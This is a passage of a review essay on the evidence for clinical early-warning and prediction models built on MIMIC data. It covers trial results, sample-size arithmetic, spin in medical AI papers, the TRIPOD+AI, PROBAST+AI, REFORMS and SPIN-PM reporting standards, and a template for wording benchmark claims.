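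*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025) provides some of the strongest evidence that a prediction tool can help. Nurses take extra measurements and write more notes when a patient worries them. CONCERN detects these patterns with a gradient boosting model and shows the whole care team a green, yellow or red icon. The researchers randomly assigned which hospital units had the icon.

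In July 2026, a team at RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers reported on a system that automatically alerts a rapid response team when a patient's score on the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial tool, reaches the highest risk level. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) gives the death rates, and *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes the staff response. Two reviews cover smaller studies, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* on sepsis alerts and *Vital sign-based Early Warning Scores in low- and middle-income countries* on simpler scores.

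| Tool | Design | Size | Result with the tool, compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Randomised by unit | 60,893 hospital stays in 74 units | Deaths 0.55% v 0.95%; mean stay 157.9 v 172.7 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index with automatic alerts | Before and after, not randomised | 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals | Deaths 18.6% v 23.1%; response team called in 37.5% v 25.3% of stays |
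| Sepsis flag with a message to a pharmacist | Randomised, one centre | 598 patients | Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28: 24.1 v 22.5 |
| Sepsis alert in Thailand | Randomised by cluster, one hospital | 574 patients | Antibiotics within an hour: 68.4% v 60.1% |
| Vital-sign scores | Five studies | Varied | No significant difference in deaths in any study; mixed results for length of stay |

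After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower with CONCERN than with usual care (95% interval 22% to 47%). According to NEJM Journal Watch, the unadjusted rates correspond to one death prevented for every 250 patients. The trial counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so it missed deaths that followed an unplanned transfer to the ICU. Such transfers were 25% more likely with CONCERN. The missed deaths probably don't explain the result, because there were only about 100 extra transfers and about 130 fewer deaths than expected at the usual-care rate.

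The 15-hour reduction in average stay is less certain. The usual-care group had 12 ICUs, compared with nine in the CONCERN group. The mortality analysis adjusted for time in an ICU, but the model used to estimate average stays did not, so some of the difference may reflect sicker patients in the usual-care group. The paper reports the reduction as 11.2%, but its averages and adjusted ratio both imply 8.6%.

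**The Epic Deterioration Index.** The study wasn't randomised, so other changes over the same period could have lowered the death rate. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjusting for differences between patients. Adjustment can't remove differences that the hospitals didn't record. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* credits staff training, alerts and response teams working together, and states that the benefit "was not produced by an algorithm". The index was already part of the hospitals' record software. If the programme saved lives, it may have done so because staff responded better to the score rather than because the score was more accurate.

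Days alive and out of hospital is a better outcome measure than length of stay, because an early death shortens a patient's stay but doesn't add to their days alive and out of hospital. In the Thai trial, staff gave antibiotics sooner, by a median of four minutes, but that alone doesn't show that patients benefited. The five studies of vital-sign scores may have been too small to detect a modest effect on deaths, so they don't prove that the scores are useless, but they do show that we can't assume that a warning score saves lives.

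All of these studies compared a tool with usual care, so they are not evidence for replacing one model with another whose AUROC is a few thousandths higher.

### How many patients a trial would need

A standard formula gives the number of patients needed to compare two averages:

patients per group = 15.7 × SD² ÷ difference²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives the trial an 80% chance of finding a true difference at the 5% significance level. The table uses the standard deviation of 5.1 days from the MIMIC-IV cohort of ICU stays in Zi and colleagues' paper.

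| True reduction in average stay | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 410 |
| 0.5 day (12 hours) | 1,600 |
| 0.1 day (2.4 hours) | 41,000 |
| 0.011 day (16 minutes) | 3.4 million |

This illustration uses MIMIC-IV ICU stays, and another hospital's stays would vary by a different amount. MiranDa's 16 minutes refer to whole hospital stays, which vary more. Their standard deviation of 6.6 days would raise the last figure to 5.7 million. Even the lower figure, based on ICU stays, means 6.8 million patients in total, about 80 times the number of ICU admissions in the discharge study.

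A trial needs far fewer patients to detect a larger effect. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, SD² is p × (1 − p), where p is the average death rate. A trial of *DeepEN*'s feeding policy would need about 1,600 patients per group to detect the claimed fall from 22.8% to 18.8%. If the true reduction were one percentage point, it would need about 27,000 per group.

A trial that randomises units instead of patients needs more people, because patients in the same unit share staff and routines:

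increase in size = 1 + (patients per unit − 1) × correlation within units

CONCERN had about 820 stays per unit. If lengths of stay within a unit had a correlation of only 0.01, a trial that randomized units of that size would need about 15,000 patients per group to detect a half-day reduction in stay. That is about nine times the 1,600 per group needed if patients were randomized individually.

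## Reporting standards and how to word the claim

Few teams that work on MIMIC could run a trial with thousands of patients per group, but they can describe a benchmark result so that nobody mistakes it for clinical benefit, which only a trial could show. **Spin** is reporting that makes findings look stronger or more widely applicable than the results support. Researchers can spin their findings without meaning to, and reviews of medical AI papers suggest that this is common.

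### How often papers overstate their results

In a 2025 conference abstract, *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, Yuan and Tan examined 423 medical AI studies published in 2023.

| Practice | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Strong statements in the body, such as "clearly shows" | 71% |
| Abstract conclusions that focus on the significant results | 56% |
| Qualifiers in the abstract that hint at stronger findings | 48% |
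| AI described as superior to what it was compared with | 35% |
| Recommendations for clinical practice without external validation in the same study | 24% |

One reviewer collected most of the data, and a second checked only the uncertain cases, so the figures that depend on judging tone are rough. The 48% is especially hard to interpret because the qualifiers included "might" as well as "very", and "might" usually weakens a claim. The 24% is more dependable because checking whether a study includes external validation takes less judgment, though an earlier paper may already have validated some of those models.

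Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, reviewed 62 studies from the first eight months of 2019 that used machine learning to build models predicting cancer outcomes such as survival. Two researchers independently extracted the data from each paper. Thirty-five studies (56%) used unjustified strong or leading words. Eleven recommended clinical use as the next step, although none of them had measured clinical utility and only three had checked calibration.

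The findings on comparisons between models are the most relevant to MIMIC. Of the 36 studies that developed more than one model, 32 compared them in the discussion. None had named the comparison as an aim or calculated how many patients it would need. In a separate count, 32 studies compared their model with one from an earlier publication, but only one of these ran both models on the same patients. The rest compared their own score with the score in the older paper, and 19 studies declared their model better. Such a comparison can easily be wrong, because the same model's score can vary between papers.

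Neither review specifically sampled MIMIC papers. Both searched medical literature databases, while many MIMIC papers appear at machine-learning conferences, so the percentages may not apply to them. But the same practices do occur in MIMIC papers. In the MiranDa paper, Wang and colleagues list recall among the scores significantly higher than the baseline's, although their table doesn't mark that gain as significant. On MIMIC-III, MiranDa also recommended slightly more interacting pairs of drugs than the baseline (6.03% against 5.97%). In the discussion, the researchers present this unfavorable result as support for the view that lowering the interaction rate may not help patients much.

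*‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 reports, explains that spin in observational studies often involves implying cause and effect. The claim that MiranDa "enhanced medication efficacy" is an example, because "efficacy" means that a drug produced an effect.

### What the standards ask for

Four sets of guidance cover different parts of the problem.

The **TRIPOD+AI statement** (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items, divided into 52 subitems, that a paper on a prediction model should report. Researchers should give confidence intervals for each model's performance, the number of patients with and without the outcome, when each input was measured, and whether the code is available. They should also name the measures they used to compare models, but no item requires a confidence interval for the difference between two models. They should give an overall interpretation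 and discuss limitations. Collins and colleagues stress that the list isn't a tool for judging quality. A paper with a serious data leak could satisfy every item if it described the leak in full.

**PROBAST+AI** (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging quality, with 16 questions about how a team developed a model and 18 about how it tested the model. They cover whether the inputs would be available when the model is needed, whether training data leaked into the test, whether the sample was large enough, and whether the team assessed calibration and net benefit. None of the questions cover code, comparisons between models or the wording of conclusions.

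**REFORMS**, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), has 32 items for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. It is the most demanding of the four on comparisons. Researchers have to justify their baselines and statistical tests, and explain how they calculated any measure of uncertainty. Three items deal with leakage. Others require the exact version of the code, a script that reproduces every result, and a description of the settings where the findings probably won't hold.

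REFORMS excludes papers whose main purpose is to improve machine-learning methods, which include much of the work on MIMIC. Kapoor and colleagues add that parts of the checklist can still help such papers, particularly if a benchmark influences real applications. A methods paper that concludes its model would benefit patients has made a scientific claim about patients, so it is reasonable to hold that claim to the full checklist.

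**SPIN-PM** (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2024) covers interpretation and wording, and describes seven spin practices and 14 "facilitators" of spin. In a spin practice, the wording doesn't match the results, as when a paper calls a model "superior" after a weak test. Facilitators make the wording hard to check. They include missing confidence intervals, comparisons that ignore differences in patients or methods, and claims of usefulness without a measure such as net benefit. In one invented example, a paper reports 95% accuracy and declares its model better than earlier work with 94%. The framework also covers disparaging an existing model to justify building a new one. It has no items on leakage or code, and its developers warn that applying it is partly subjective and that nobody should use it as a score.

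### Which failures they would catch

In the table, "partly" means that following the standard would give readers information that could reveal the problem, but the standard doesn't require anyone to check for it.

| Failure | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | REFORMS | SPIN-PM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "±" without an explanation, as for HyMaTE | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| No reported tuning of the baselines, as for S²G-Net | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
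| Diagnosis codes assigned after discharge | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| A cohort that other teams can't rebuild | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Clinical benefit claimed from a benchmark score | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Reported numbers that contradict each other | No | No | Partly | No |
| A real gain that is too small to matter | No | No | No | No |

A reviewer using PROBAST+AI could still miss the leak from diagnosis codes. The tool defines data leakage as development data getting into the test data, which doesn't describe a billing code assigned after discharge. That problem falls under a separate question about whether the inputs were available in time.

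The last row of the table shows the largest gap for MIMIC papers. None of the four standards requires a smallest worthwhile difference, so a paper could follow all of them and still present a gain of 0.001 in AUROC as progress. The standards also don't cover how often other teams have used the same public test set.

These standards are also hard to apply to MiranDa, because they are for models that predict, while MiranDa recommends treatment. A reader using SPIN-PM would flag the claim about efficacy, but to see why it fails, they would also have to notice that MiranDa's search for similar patients ignores how ill they were.

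### Whether checklists change papers

The clearest evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that introduced a checklist in 2019. According to Kapoor and colleagues, about half of the papers submitted in 2018 included the code and data needed to reproduce the results. The share rose to over 75% after the checklist was introduced, although sharing remained optional. This is a before-and-after comparison, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. It also covers only code and data sharing, which a reviewer can check quickly, and doesn't show that the claims became more modest.

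Authors can also easily satisfy a checklist without achieving its purpose. TRIPOD+AI requires only "details of the availability" of code, so a paper that offers its code on request would comply. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had offered to share data on request but, in 93% of cases, didn't share it.

In the cancer review, only five of the 62 studies from 2019 cited any reporting guideline, and only three cited TRIPOD, although the original checklist dates from 2015. Two of those three included analyses that their methods sections hadn't mentioned. The third called its model's performance "superior" without reporting the models it outperformed. Three papers are too few to judge the guideline, but they show that citing it doesn't guarantee good reporting or careful wording.

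SPIN-PM is too recent for a similar test. The protocol for *Artificial Intelligence Prognostic Models for Healthcare‐Associated Infection Prediction in Adult Intensive Care*, a planned review, includes using the framework to look for spin. That would help the review's readers, but it isn't evidence that SPIN-PM has changed how researchers write.

### A reporting template for MIMIC comparisons

The template below fills the gaps on paired differences and worthwhile gains. Its invented example compares a new neural network with gradient boosting for predicting death in hospital.

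| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort | MIMIC version, link to the query, patients and outcomes after each exclusion | 30,000 adults, first ICU stay only, still in the ICU at 48 hours; 3,600 died |
| Split | Unit of division, counts in the test set, earlier uses of that set | Split by patient; 6,000 test patients, 720 deaths; test set used once |
| Meaning of "±" | What changed between scores, and how many times | Standard deviation over ten training seeds, same split |
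| Strongest simple baseline | Its inputs and tuning, compared with the new model's | Gradient boosting, same inputs, 50 tuning trials for each model |
| Paired difference | Gain on the same patients, with a 95% interval | AUROC 0.853 against 0.850; gain 0.003 (−0.003 to 0.009) |
| Smallest worthwhile difference | The value, who set it and when | 2 more deaths flagged per 1,000 patients, with no more false alarms; set by ICU staff before testing |
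| Result on that scale | Gain in the same unit, with its interval | 0.3 more per 1,000 (−1.1 to 1.8) |
| Scope | Which patients and which use the evidence covers | One hospital, past records; effect on care not tested |

The result on the staff's scale comes from the patients on whom the two models disagreed. Suppose both models raise the same number of false alarms. The new network flags 11 deaths that gradient boosting misses, and misses nine that gradient boosting flags. It therefore flags two more deaths overall among 6,000 patients, or 0.3 per 1,000. The standard error of this difference is about √(11 + 9) ÷ 6 = 0.75 per 1,000, which gives the interval in the table.

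The whole interval is below 2 per 1,000, so the abstract could conclude, "The new network did not improve on gradient boosting by an amount that ICU staff considered worthwhile." This conclusion is firm, and it is more useful to a hospital than knowing that the network had the highest AUROC.

If a team has no clinical partner to set a smallest worthwhile difference, it can leave that row empty and say so. The team can still report a benchmark gain, but it has no basis for calling it clinically meaningful.

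### Two published claims at the strength of their evidence

Wang and colleagues conclude their abstract with the claim about medication efficacy. Their results support something closer to this:

> In 30 random splits of 35,926 MIMIC-III stays, past patients who received drugs similar to MiranDa's recommendations stayed 0.011 day (16 minutes) less on average than those matched to the baseline's recommendations. They stayed 0.038 day (55 minutes) longer than those matched to the doctors' prescriptions. All these patients left hospital alive. We did not estimate the effect of the drugs on length of stay.

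The new version specifies which patients' stays were measured, making clear that nobody received the model's recommendations. It also includes the comparison with doctors, which the abstract leaves out. It doesn't call the 16 minutes statistically significant, because the published test treated 30 overlapping splits as independent.

The claim that S²G-Net is highly effective at predicting ICU stays has a different problem. Zi and colleagues measured what they set out to measure, the accuracy of a forecast, but "highly effective" has no definite meaning without a comparison or a use. A more exact version would be:

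> On 9,803 test stays from MIMIC-IV, S²G-Net had a mean absolute error of 1.88 days, compared with 1.93 for the next best model. The difference of 72 minutes was not significant over five training runs. R² was significantly higher (0.43 against 0.40). The inputs included diagnosis codes that may have been assigned after discharge, and more than half of the patients left the ICU before the 48 hours of input data ended. We did not measure the error separately for patients still in the ICU at 48 hours.

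If the researchers fixed the problems with the codes and the early departures, the claim would not need the qualifications in the last two sentences.

### Restraint in recent papers

*IngMamba* (Fan, Li and Zhu, August 2026) presents a drug recommendation model for MIMIC-IV that accounts for interactions between active ingredients. Its Jaccard score was 0.498, compared with 0.449 for a baseline that the team rebuilt and ran on the same data, and 0.478 published by another team for a model called DATR. Although many papers would have claimed the best result so far, Fan and colleagues explicitly decline to, because the DATR team selected and split its patients differently, and such differences can easily change scores by as much as the gain. IngMamba's lead over DATR is only 2.0 points, while SafeDrug's score on MIMIC-III varied by 5.7 points between papers.

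They are less careful elsewhere. They attribute the improvement over their own baseline to the ingredient data, but their formula shows that the baseline also lacks a second component, which rewards drug combinations that doctors often prescribe. That component could raise the Jaccard score by itself, and their limitations section admits that they haven't tested the components separately. The draft also contains unfinished editing notes, including a comment that the "±" values are unexplained and identical for both models. Their caution about one comparison is therefore no reason to trust the others.

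*GRAPE* (2026), which describes a model for explaining diagnoses from chest X-rays, shows that a paper can be cautious in its claims and still report a strong result. With a single training seed, the model led by 7.73 percentage points on a measure of how well it located disease in the image. The paper reports that this lead was not significant over several seeds (p = 0.64) and bases its main claim on a different dataset, where the gain in F1 was 13.8 points (p = 0.0013).

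### Whether venues reward bold claims

Researchers may object that a modest abstract will lose to a bolder one, and people who study spin largely agree that this pressure exists. Andaur Navarro and colleagues blame the academic reward system and the preference of journals and funders for positive, novel findings. They accept that some emphasis may be necessary for a sound and important study to stand out. Dhiman and colleagues add that large investments in AI create a need to show success, which can lead to unfair comparisons.

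None of this evidence measures how much a cautious abstract reduces a paper's chance of acceptance. In Yuan and Tan's sample, 44% of the studies did not focus their abstract conclusions selectively on significant results, and journals still published them. The sample didn't include rejected papers, though, so cautious papers could still be accepted less often. An early-career researcher may reasonably worry about that, which is why the rules of conferences and journals matter more than advice to individuals.

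The changes that Kapoor and colleagues describe mostly concern code and methods. The NeurIPS and ICML conferences now use checklists that cover training details. *Nature Methods* reviews code as well as text. The strictest level of one set of open-science standards requires a journal to reproduce the results before publication, which can be slow. The editors of one special issue spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 papers and succeeded with seven.

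TRIPOD+AI includes a separate 13-item checklist for abstracts, which requires the number of participants and outcome events, and performance estimates with confidence intervals. An editor could enforce these items with little work and without access to MIMIC. MiranDa's abstract would have needed revision because it reports no patient numbers, performance scores or confidence intervals.
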